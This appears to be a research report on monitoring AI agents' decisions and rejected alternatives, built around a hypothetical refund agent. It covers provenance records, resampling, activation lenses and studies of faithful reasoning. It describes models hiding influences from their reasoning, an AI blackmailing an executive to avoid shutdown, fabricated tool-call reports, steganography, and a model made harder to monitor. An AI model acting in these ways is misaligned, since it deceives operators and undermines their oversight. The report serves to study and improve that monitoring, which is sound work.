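A structured record puts the decision and its context into fixed fields, so that software can count them across thousands of runs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) builds its record on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how data came about. PROV has three basic categories: data, activities, and the people or programs responsible for them. *PROV-AGENT* adds categories for an AI agent, its tools, and each call to a model. The record links each call to its prompt, the model's name and settings, and the response. A software wrapper captures these as they pass between the agent and the model, so the agent does not have to report them.

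One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics simulation predicts the results of several possible control settings, and another program scores them. A language model, GPT-4o, then picks one, and that choice becomes an input to the decision about the next layer. In one sample query, a user asks what the agent decided for layer 2, which scored options it had, and what reasoning it gave. The query follows the links back from the decision to the scores, the simulation results and the model's response.

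This design gives strong evidence of availability because a separate program generates the options before the agent sees them. The refund shop could do the same by having its stock and policy systems list the permitted options for each request. The design records only the reasoning contained in the response, so an option the model did not mention appears only in the list of scores. Souza and colleagues demonstrated their queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure whether the retrieved reasoning explained the choices.

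#### The Agent Execution Record

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure propose the Agent Execution Record, in which the agent has to state its reasons. The design comes partly from early use with an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. For every step, the record stores the tool calls, the number of the plan the agent was following, and three statements by the agent: its intent (why it chose the action), its observation (what it concluded from the result) and its inference (what it will therefore do differently). Separate files hold the successive plans, the final verdict, and details such as the model version and the authority under which the agent acted.

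The case for recording intent is that identical actions can have different reasons. In one run, a diagnostic agent may check a database's connection software because it is working through every layer of the system in order. In another, it may make exactly the same tool call because it recognised a code in the error message. Vispute and Kadam accept that someone could often extract the reason from the model's free text afterwards, but argue that these reasons would vary too much in form and completeness to compare across runs.

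The worked example starts with a ticket about clients being unable to connect to a database on a three-machine cluster. The agent's first plan is to check whether the database's network name resolves to addresses, whether the "listeners" that accept connections are running, whether the network works, and what has changed recently.

In step 1, the agent looks up the name, receives three addresses, and records that name resolution is healthy. In step 2, it checks the listeners and finds that machines 1 and 2 are fine but machine 3 has none. It infers that the missing listener explains the failed connections, but it still doesn't know why the listener stopped. It therefore replaces its first plan with one that concentrates on machine 3, and records step 2 as the trigger. In steps 3 and 4, it examines that machine's cluster status and system logs. It concludes that the machine ran out of memory,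 and the record lists steps 2, 3 and 4 as the evidence. Step 1 is not part of that chain because it only ruled out a possible cause.

The verdict also has a field called "alternatives_rejected", where the agent lists two alternatives as ruled out by step 1. It rejects a fault in the network name because all the addresses resolved, and a network partition, in which some machines lose contact with others, because all the machines were reachable.

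These alternatives are diagnoses; the plans contain the actions that the agent considered and dropped. The first plan included checking the network and reviewing recent changes, but the agent did neither in its four steps. It also had not properly ruled out the second diagnosis it rejected. The lookup in step 1 translated a name into addresses, which does not test whether the machines can reach one another, and the agent never ran the planned network check. A monitor that only counted entries in the field would still record that the agent had considered and eliminated two alternatives.

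A refund version would need a field for actions, with an entry such as "replacement", a reason such as "out of stock", and a pointer to the stock check. The shop could then count how many refusals include a replacement among the rejected options, or how often the agent rejects one without a stock check. Such records take little storage. Vispute and Kadam estimate 25 to 130 kilobytes for a stylised ten-step investigation, compared with about 560 kilobytes for saving the agent's accumulated state at every step.

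The bigger drawback is that the agent has to cooperate. It fills in the reasoning fields itself and may do so inaccurately, although the design includes an independent log for checking the tool calls. Asking for the fields may also change the agent's behaviour. Vispute and Kadam write that structured annotations often improve a model's responses. If so, asking for rejected alternatives may prompt the agent to think of some. The baseline would then describe how the agent behaves when it has to fill in the fields, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise.

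### Repeating the same decision

Resampling requires no explanation from the agent. The operator returns the model to the same point many times and counts what it does. For the broken kettle, the procedure has four steps:

1. Save everything the model had received when the decision began, including its instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls, along with the model version and the setting that controls randomness.
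2. Let the model continue from that state 100 times, with each continuation independent of the others.
3. Stop each continuation when the agent proposes an action, before any tool runs, so that the customer does not receive 70 refunds.
4. Label each continuation by its action and count the labels.

Suppose 100 repeats produce 70 full refunds, 24 replacements, 6 partial refunds, and no escalations or refusals. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* repeats is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For full refunds this is √(0.70 × 0.30/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. The standard errors for replacements and partial refunds are 4.3 and 2.4 points. Halving these standard errors would take 400 repeats.

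The formula misleadingly gives an error of zero for the two options that never occurred. An option with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ chance of never appearing in 100 repeats. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the data are compatible with an escalation probability of up to about 3%. An option the agent would choose 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing.

Repeating individual requests also shows whether the agent decides by chance or by a firm rule, which past decisions alone don't show. In the earlier example, 62 of 100 customers with broken kettles received a full refund. The agent may have given each customer a 62% chance of a full refund, or it may have followed a firm rule that favoured 62 of them because of some detail in their orders. Under the firm rule, nearly all the repeats of any one request would end the same way, and no alternative would appear.

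#### Which sentences matter

The saved state can also come from partway through the reasoning. *Thought Branches*, by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), uses such restarts to test whether a sentence affects the outcome. The researchers keep the text before the sentence, have the model write 100 new continuations, and select those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the actions that follow with those that follow the original sentence.

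For the refund agent, this would test whether the sentence "I could pass this to a colleague" affected what the agent did next. Suppose 30 of 100 continuations end in escalation when the sentence is present, and 28 of 100 when another sentence replaces it. The standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, so a 2-point gap gives no sign that mentioning escalation affected the agent's decision.

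A model may also return to an idea after it has been removed once. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to resample before an idea stays out of the rest of the text, and measure the effect only in runs where it does. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Statements about self-preservation stayed out of the text after about one to four resamples, and removing them barely changed the outcome, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of models solving problems, likewise found larger effects for sentences about planning and uncertainty than for those that carried out calculations or recalled facts.

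Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences of six kinds into the model's reasoning, including ones that raised alternative options, and compared handwritten versions with versions the model had produced at that point. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. The model's own sentences also changed the final outcomes more. An operator who types "consider escalating" into an agent's reasoning and sees no change may therefore underestimate how much the agent's own thoughts of escalation affect its behaviour.

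Resampling can detect only alternatives that the model sometimes chooses. Macar and colleagues asked a small model whether to interview a job candidate and ran each prompt 100 times. They used the eight prompts that gave variable answers, which averaged 46.3% "yes". If a model always answers "yes", resampling shows no alternative, even if the prompt includes both options and the model's reasoning compares them.

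The other limit is the amount of computation required. Repeating each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily decisions 100 times would take 100,000 extra runs a day. Repeating only ten of them would take 1,000, about as many as the agent's ordinary work. Testing every sentence in a 40-sentence chain of thought takes 4,000 continuations for a single request. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. For the job applications, they needed fewer runs because they restarted the model only once from each sentence and pooled similar sentences across 500 runs per candidate. Repeating a decision from the beginning needs only ordinary access to the model, but restarting it in the middle requires a way to give the model unfinished reasoning to continue.

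### Why token probabilities do not measure actions

Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An operator who can read these probabilities gets a list of alternatives with almost no extra computation. But these alternatives are pieces of text, and several texts can express the same action.

Suppose the refund agent would write "Replace the kettle" with probability 0.35, "Refund in full" with 0.30 and "Full refund" with 0.25, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Replacement is the most probable wording, but a full refund is the most probable action, at 0.55. In general, the probability of an action is the sum over all the texts *w* that amount to it:

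P(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*w* | *s*)

Nobody can list every such text for an agent that writes freely, so in practice the operator estimates the sum by sampling outputs and labelling them, as with the kettle.

A single token can also matter a great deal without naming an action. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school mathematics problems. In one, a small model writes "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then leaves the child whose birthday it is out of the count. When the researchers reduce the model's preference for common tokens, it writes "invited" instead of the comma and reaches the right answer. Nothing about the two tokens themselves showed that one would lead to a wrong total. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for such turning points systematically by sampling continuations from alternative tokens, which it says takes a lot of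 computation.

Even when a single token stands for an action, its probability depends on the reasoning before it. Once the agent has written "so a full refund is right", the probability of "full" may be 0.99, even if 30 of 100 fresh attempts would have ended differently. In the job application test, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Token probabilities at the moment of action therefore measure how likely the model is to act on the reasoning it has already written, and can miss alternatives it might have reached by reasoning differently.

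#### Comparing actions by their meaning

Numbered options create a further problem, because the same number can mean different things in different situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, illustrate this with a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. They want to infer from the agent's behaviour in the first scene what it would have done in the second.

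Earlier methods made this inference about tokens. Drawing a token at random is equivalent to adding random noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. When the agent picks "2", these methods infer that the noise probably favoured "2" and reuse that noise in the new scene. This makes "2" more likely there too, so the agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to confront the lion.

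Pona and colleagues add a variable *Y* for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. Their method first infers the random influences on *Y* from the observed meaning, then uses them to predict *Y* in the new situation, and finally converts the prediction back into actions. For an action *a′* in a new situation *s′*, the last step uses Bayes' rule:

P(*a′* | *y′*, *s′*) = P(*y′* | *s′*, *a′*) × P(*a′* | *s′*) / P(*y′* | *s′*)

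For the refund agent, *Y* could be whether the customer gets back the full value of the purchase. Suppose the agent chose option 2, a full refund, for the kettle. For a broken toaster, option 1 is a replacement, option 2 a refusal and option 3 a full refund, with ordinary probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A token-level method would raise the probability of refusal, because it is now option 2. If the customer is instead certain to get full value again, the probability of refusal drops to zero, and the other two rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a replacement and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a full refund.

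Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level method. The comparison favours their method because it is designed to preserve the profession. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, was also an old model when the paper appeared. Someone also has to choose a useful *Y*. If the categories are too broad, the method can't distinguish full refunds from replacements, as in the toaster example.

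A baseline of alternatives only needs to record each option by its meaning, such as "full refund", rather than as "2" or a particular phrase. The refund agent's tool calls already supply most of these meanings, because a payment of the full price is a full refund however the agent words its message.

### Alternatives inside the model

A model may represent an option that it neither writes down nor chooses. Two lines of work look for such options in its activations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses route-finding puzzles with two correct paths and one decoy that share no points. It tests whether, before any output, the model's internal state contains more information about the correct path it did not take than about the decoy. A model that solved the puzzles more reliably also carried relatively more information about the second correct path. However, finding information in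 the activations does not establish that the model used it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly the current activations dispose the model to produce that token now or later, using effects averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a ranked list of words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens ranked "Soccer" high. Across 14 categories, the lens's ranking of ten candidate answers typically correlated strongly with their ranking by output probability, so the lens also showed the runners-up.

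Another test was less encouraging for monitoring alternatives. The model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that fitted the outcome appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the internal representations of the two strategies reversed the model's choice, so the representation affected the decision. If refund decisions work in the same way, "escalate" might be absent from the lens because the model never considered it, or because it had already dismissed it.

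The lens also works mainly for concepts that correspond to one token, so it suits "refund" better than "partial refund". It needs access to activations, which operators of open models have. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found that ten short prompts seemed to be enough to prepare the lens. The lens is a reasonable basis for research on unstated alternatives, but a word high on its list is only a candidate for something the agent considered.

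### What a baseline of alternatives could reveal

Suppose the refund shop has a written rule that every order above a certain price goes to a member of staff, and this rule accounts for all 100 daily escalations. In another 300 requests a day, the agent considers escalation in its reasoning for other reasons, such as signs of fraud, and decides against it. After an update to its instructions, the agent considers escalation in only 30 of those requests. It still escalates 100 expensive orders and settles the others as before, so the decision baseline does not change. The shop could take the fall from 300 to 30 as a warning that the agent has stopped looking for fraud, before a fraudulent request arrives.

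The change could also be harmless, because a new model may write shorter reasoning or a clearer policy may have settled cases that used to need thought. The shop could check by running a stored set of suspicious requests many times. If the agent used to escalate one of them in 40 of 100 runs and now does so in 10, the difference of 30 percentage points is more than five times its standard error of 5.7. A decision baseline would eventually detect such a drop too, because the expected number of escalations in a day is the sum of the escalation probabilities of that day's requests. But this could take a long time if suspicious requests arrive only once or twice a month.

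Repeats could also give early warning that a decision may change. Suppose the shop runs its agent at the least random setting, so the kettle request nearly always ends in a full refund. Repeats at a more random setting might show replacements rising from 24% to 45% over several updates while the live decision stays the same. A further small change could then switch the live decision to a replacement.

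Vispute and Kadam propose comparing two versions of an agent on 50 stored investigations. This would show, among other things, a "hypothesis breadth change", meaning a change in how many explanations the agent considers. They describe a plan for evaluating the record but give no results for this measure. Macar and colleagues show that alternatives and their effects can be measured within a single decision, but they did not follow an agent through updates or count false alarms.

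A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could remove the fraud guidance from one copy of an agent, confirm that its decisions on ordinary requests stay the same, and see which measures of alternatives change. They would also need to test harmless updates, such as an instruction to reason more briefly, to see how often the same measures give false alarms.

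## How far recorded reasoning and alternatives can be trusted

Suppose the refund agent turns down a request about a broken kettle, and its record lists "replacement" as a rejected option with the reason "out of stock". A monitor that treats this entry as evidence of how the agent decided makes four assumptions:

1. The agent weighed a replacement before it chose to refuse.
2. That weighing affected the choice.
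3. The record captured the considerations that mattered.
4. The same kind of entry will mean the same thing next month, after a change of model or instructions.

The inference requires all four conditions to hold. If each held in a hypothetical 90% of the runs where the earlier ones held, all four would hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of runs. Experiments have tested some of these conditions, mostly by studying faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the action.

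### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Much of the early evidence comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran such tests in 2023, and Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the two studies found that models frequently based their answer on the hint and left it out of their reasoning.

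A refund agent could also leave an influence on its decision out of its recorded reasoning. A note in the customer's file that reads "possible time-waster" might lead the agent to refuse a refund it would otherwise have given in full, while its chain of thought covers only the return period. Anyone reading the record would see an ordinary application of policy.

These tests show that omissions happen, but they are a poor guide to how often. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hint test involves one known cue and one predefined effect, and that good results may not carry over. It cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the planted cue gives researchers nothing to measure.

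### Explanations as predictions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases from seven public datasets and asked each model to choose between two answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease, and explain its choice. They paired these cases with similar ones that differed in at most two features, making 7,000 pairs. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to the second case in each pair, once without its explanation for the first and once with it.

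With *A₀* for the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *A₁* for their accuracy with it, the measure is:

gain = (*A₁* − *A₀*) / (1 − *A₀*)

If observers predicted the refund agent's decisions correctly 70% of the time without its explanations and 76% of the time with them, the gain would be 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user.

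In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the newer commercial models ranged from 5.8% to 8.8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

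All these tasks were single judgements about short descriptions, so the rates may differ for an agent that calls tools. If the 7% rate applied to the refund agent, about 70 of its 1,000 daily explanations would mislead a reader. The stated reasons could still be useful in bulk, since a marked shift across thousands of explanations probably reflects a real change, but one explanation would be weak evidence of why the agent refused a particular refund.

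An operator can sometimes test a recorded reason by changing the fact it cites and running the request again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test. In one of their examples, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. A complete investigation cost about one to two dollars. To test the refund agent's record, the shop could change the stock check's result to "in stock" and repeat the request 30 times. If the agent still refused 28 times, the shortage was not the main reason.

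Reading the model's internal state is a less promising check, at least for now. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools that describe another model's activations and asked it to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

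### Reasoning that steers actions

Other experiments show that written reasoning can control what an agent does next. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job reverses a file's lock status and announces which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

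The researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by making pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was initially locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the two texts. In a second set of pairs, the background job had reversed the lock once, so the model could not just read off the current value. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

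| Model and set of pairs | File locked, own reasoning | File locked, reasoning from the unlocked version | File unlocked, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, lock never changed (114 pairs) | 0 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lock never changed (104 pairs) | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, lock reversed once (122 pairs) | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lock reversed once (303 pairs) | 7 | 12 | 12 |

In the first three rows, the agent followed the borrowed reasoning against the evidence in its own history. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file after a reversal, even when the file was unlocked, so swapping the reasoning could change few decisions.

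In a further test on saved prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. When that reasoning was replaced with the same number of dots, the rate was 47%, so the benefit did not come from extra text alone. In another test, editing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked changed the move in just one pair. The action seems to follow the reasoning's conclusion and plan more closely than it follows any single statement of fact. For the refund agent, the sentence "so I will refuse" may predict the next action better than the entry "out of stock".

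The experiment used two small models from one developer in a very simple environment, and Mouseli and Moayedi did not test whether a monitor could use the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in simple grid worlds, where agents forced to act also followed reasoning copied from other decisions.

These results are compatible with the hint studies, because written reasoning can cause an action and still leave out some of the action's causes. The note "possible time-waster" could lead the refund agent to write that the return period has expired, and that sentence could then lead it to refuse the refund. A swap would show that the written reasoning produced the refusal, and a hint test would show that the reasoning left out the note that had shaped it.

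#### From reasoning to conclusion to action

A monitor can also check whether each step of the record follows from the one before. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, did this with agents playing poker, where software can calculate a reasonable action for every hand. The agents almost always carried out the decision they had stated. When they stated it in a tag, the tag and the action disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When software instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent disagreement rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, because the agents often mentioned several options in passing and the software picked the wrong one. An operator who checked the refund agent with this kind of text search could mistake the search's errors for a serious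 fault in the agent.

The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. Wang had Haiku state its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify a call, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the minimum at 16.7%, and restated a rule to raise if the first figure exceeded the second by more than 5 points. It then called, describing the hand as marginal. Such misapplications made up 33.4% of the 653 errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5% of the misapplications were too cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner made fewer of these mistakes (8% of its interpretable errors). The study is a single-author preprint, but it mainly compares the agent's stated rule with its stated decision, and that comparison doesn't depend on Wang's poker strategy being correct.

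An agent in the refund shop would make a similar mistake if it wrote "full refund if the fault is confirmed", confirmed the fault, and then paid half "to be safe". A monitor could detect this from the record alone, provided that the facts, the rule and the decision have separate fields. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a related fault, action mismatch, in which an action contradicts the purpose stated in the preceding reasoning step. A judge, which may be another language model, compares that purpose with the action's type, tool and arguments.

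The size of such gaps also depends on the model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how often agents recognised that a task required a tool but did not call it, and how often they made the reverse mistake. The two rates differed by 42.58 percentage points for one version of a large Qwen3 model and by 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering.

### Reasoning written after the choice

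A written comparison of options doesn't establish that the agent was weighing them as it wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2026 that calls some reasoning "performative" because the model goes on writing long after its answer is fixed. An agent may therefore write a paragraph comparing a refund with a replacement after it has already chosen between them.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish this kind of rationalisation from two other ways in which readable reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may need to write text to compute its answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. It may also hide information in its choice or order of words (steganography). Hint tests can detect rationalisation. Researchers test whether the model depends on the text by shortening or altering it and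 checking whether performance drops. They test for hidden information by paraphrasing the text, since a drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording mattered. No single test covers all three problems, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of tests.

Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, according to 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The agent needed it in the file-lock task to keep track of changes, but many refund requests are simpler. A model probably doesn't need to write anything to decide that a kettle broken on arrival deserves a refund, so there is less reason to trust the text it does write. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that written reasoning may not be reliable even when the task requires it.

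### Monitorability, and why it changes between models

In practice, operators often need to know whether a monitor can detect a fault from the agent's reasoning, even if that reasoning is not a complete account. Researchers call this monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores it by multiplying the monitor's sensitivity (the share of positive cases it detects) by its specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly passes). A monitor that detected 80% of wrongful refusals and passed 90% of sound ones would score 0.72. One that flagged every refusal would score 0, because its specificity would be 0.

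Davies and Bearman also recommend comparing a monitor given only the agent's actions with one also given its reasoning. If both detect the same wrongful refusals, the reasoning doesn't help detect them, however faithful it is.

A new model can be harder to monitor than the one before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they give little information about how often it would conceal its reasons in ordinary work. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. According to Davies and Bearman, Google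 DeepMind has also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remains legible and informative.

This is a problem for any baseline built on reasoning. If the refund agent mentions fraud less often after the model changes, the shop again has to replay stored suspicious requests to learn whether the agent's decisions have changed too. The shop should then start a new baseline for the reasoning, even if the old baseline for decisions still fits.

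### Weaknesses of structured records

Recording reasons in fixed fields makes them easier to count, but not more truthful. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge four risks of having the agent fill in the reasoning fields of their Agent Execution Record.

The agent may rationalise, giving a coherent reason that played no part in the decision. It may also fill a field with plausible but uninformative text. For example, "A replacement would not be appropriate in this case" would fit any refusal, and a monitor that only checks whether the field is completed would accept it. A stricter format could require facts that can be checked, such as the stock level and the time of the query, but the agent could still choose those facts after making its decision.

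Models also differ in how they explain themselves. In Wang's poker experiments, Flash-Lite supplied a readable decision tag in all its responses, Haiku in 95% and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 62%. An operator who switched from Haiku to DeepSeek-Reasoner would see many more missing entries, but these would be weak evidence of how well the new model played. Similarly, one model might list three rejected options for each refund request and another only one, even if both considered the same number.

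Asking an agent for structured reasons may produce more words without more insight, and it may also change the agent's decisions. Wang tested an instruction to apply the stated rule mechanically, without adding qualifications, and it cut the share of decisions that misapplied the rule from 13.9% to 6.8%. That instruction was meant to change behaviour, but a request for reasons can do so unintentionally. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking for explanations made a model's predictions worse. It also notes that explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so a single explanation should not be treated as conclusive.

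The shop can measure the effect on its own agent by running 1,000 stored requests with and without the fields. If the agent escalated 100 requests without the fields and 140 with them, the difference would be 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. The fields would probably be making the agent more cautious. The shop could keep them, but it would need to use them in every run and build its decision baseline from runs that included them.

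### Comparing reported tool calls with independent logs

Vispute and Kadam reply that self-reported reasons can still be useful. Doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reports, and both remain central to audits. They add that some of an agent's claims can be checked against what it did, and they describe three pieces of software that record its activity independently:

- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response that passes through it.
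- A hook in the command shell logs each command before it runs.
- A background process logs when files are created, changed or deleted.

The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After each run, another program compares them with the agent's own record, looking for unreported actions, reported actions that did not happen, and differences in the tools or inputs. In one case, a deployed agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

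The program then gives the run a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score has five parts: coverage of tool-server calls, coverage of shell commands, the rate at which tool names match, the rate of fabricated calls and the rate of hidden ones. Vispute and Kadam do not explain how to combine them, and a simple average can hide a serious fabrication. If the refund agent reports four calls, including a stock check it never made, its fabrication rate is 25%. With the other four parts perfect, the average would still be 0.95, even though the invented check was the only evidence for rejecting a replacement. Operators should therefore examine fabricated and hidden calls separately instead of relying on the total.

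A high score also leaves most of the reasoning unverified. The agent may have checked the stock and reported the result correctly, but refused because of the note in the customer's file. The run would still score 1, because its tool calls would match the log. Rejected alternatives are especially hard to verify because they leave no call to compare. The unsupported rejection of a network partition in Vispute and Kadam's database example would also pass, because the agent did make the lookup it cited.

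The logs also have gaps. If the agent runs a Python script, the shell log will contain the command that started it, but not necessarily the network requests the script makes. Finding those would require a separate record of network traffic.

The comparison can still expose some unsupported claims. If the agent says it will rule out a fault in the network name, the independent log shows whether it ran a relevant check. Vispute and Kadam plan to measure this consistency and have experts rate the stated intent in 50 randomly chosen steps. If the experts judged 45 of the 50 correct, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 8 percentage points either side of 90%. The paper reports no fidelity scores from real use, so it is unclear how often agents misreport their tool calls or how many false mismatches the software produces.

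### Missing, outdated and sensitive records

Many operators cannot obtain the full reasoning, because providers of commercial models may return only a summary or nothing. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the original text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to the raw text, but a refund shop would not normally qualify. If the shop builds its baseline from summaries, a change in how the provider writes them could look like a change in the agent. The shop could instead ask the agent for structured reasons, but the agent would be writing these as a second account for the record.

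Earlier reasoning may also disappear during a run. The standard chat formats for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove it from the prompt before the next turn, as Mouseli and Moayedi note, so an operator who saves only the final prompt loses the reasoning behind the earlier steps. Agents on long tasks may also summarise parts of their history to save space, which loses more detail. Saving each step as it happens avoids these losses for the monitor, although the agent continues with the shortened version.

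Notes that do survive can be out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and they then locked the file. When the agent acted without reasoning again, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 if they had been removed. When it reasoned again with the notes still there, it moved the file in 21 cases. Similarly, if the refund agent keeps a note that a kettle is out of stock, it may go on rejecting replacements after more kettles are delivered. The recorded reason would then be false, even though it accurately described what the agent relied on.

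Full traces also contain sensitive material. A customer may mention an illness or a bereavement when explaining why a return is late, and the agent may repeat this in its reasoning. Vispute and Kadam's design lets operators remove individual fields from records they keep for longer. This protects the customer, but if the agent made an exception because of the illness, removing any mention of it also removes the explanation. The shop could keep a category such as "exception for personal circumstances" and delete the details.

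Storage is a smaller problem for a business of this size. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation takes up to 130 kilobytes. At that size, 1,000 requests a day would take up about 47 gigabytes a year. Retention settings may matter more. Vispute and Kadam's software keeps 50 records by default and removes records after 14 days. If the shop's requests arrived evenly around the clock, the software would reach the 50-record limit in 72 minutes, long before it had enough records for a baseline of rejected alternatives.

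### What official guidance and law ask operators to log

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends monitoring user prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. It also recommends using behavioural baselines or rules to detect unusual patterns, and flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. It tells operators to check agents' reports against system logs using several independent monitoring systems, and to deny agents write access to those logs.

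Article 12 of the EU AI Act is binding law but less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring both the system after it reaches the market and its operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the period of each use and the input data that led to a match. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would.

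| What to record | Joint guidance | Article 12 | How reliably an operator can record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, inputs and results | Recommended | Not named, but often relevant events | Well, if software outside the agent writes the log |
| Decisions and actions | Recommended | Not named, but often relevant events | Well when they produce a tool call, less well when they appear only in text |
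| Internal reasoning | Recommended | Not named | The text can be saved if the provider supplies it, but nobody can confirm that it is complete |
| Differences between stated intentions and behaviour | Recommended | Not named | Partly, because only the behaviour has an independent record |
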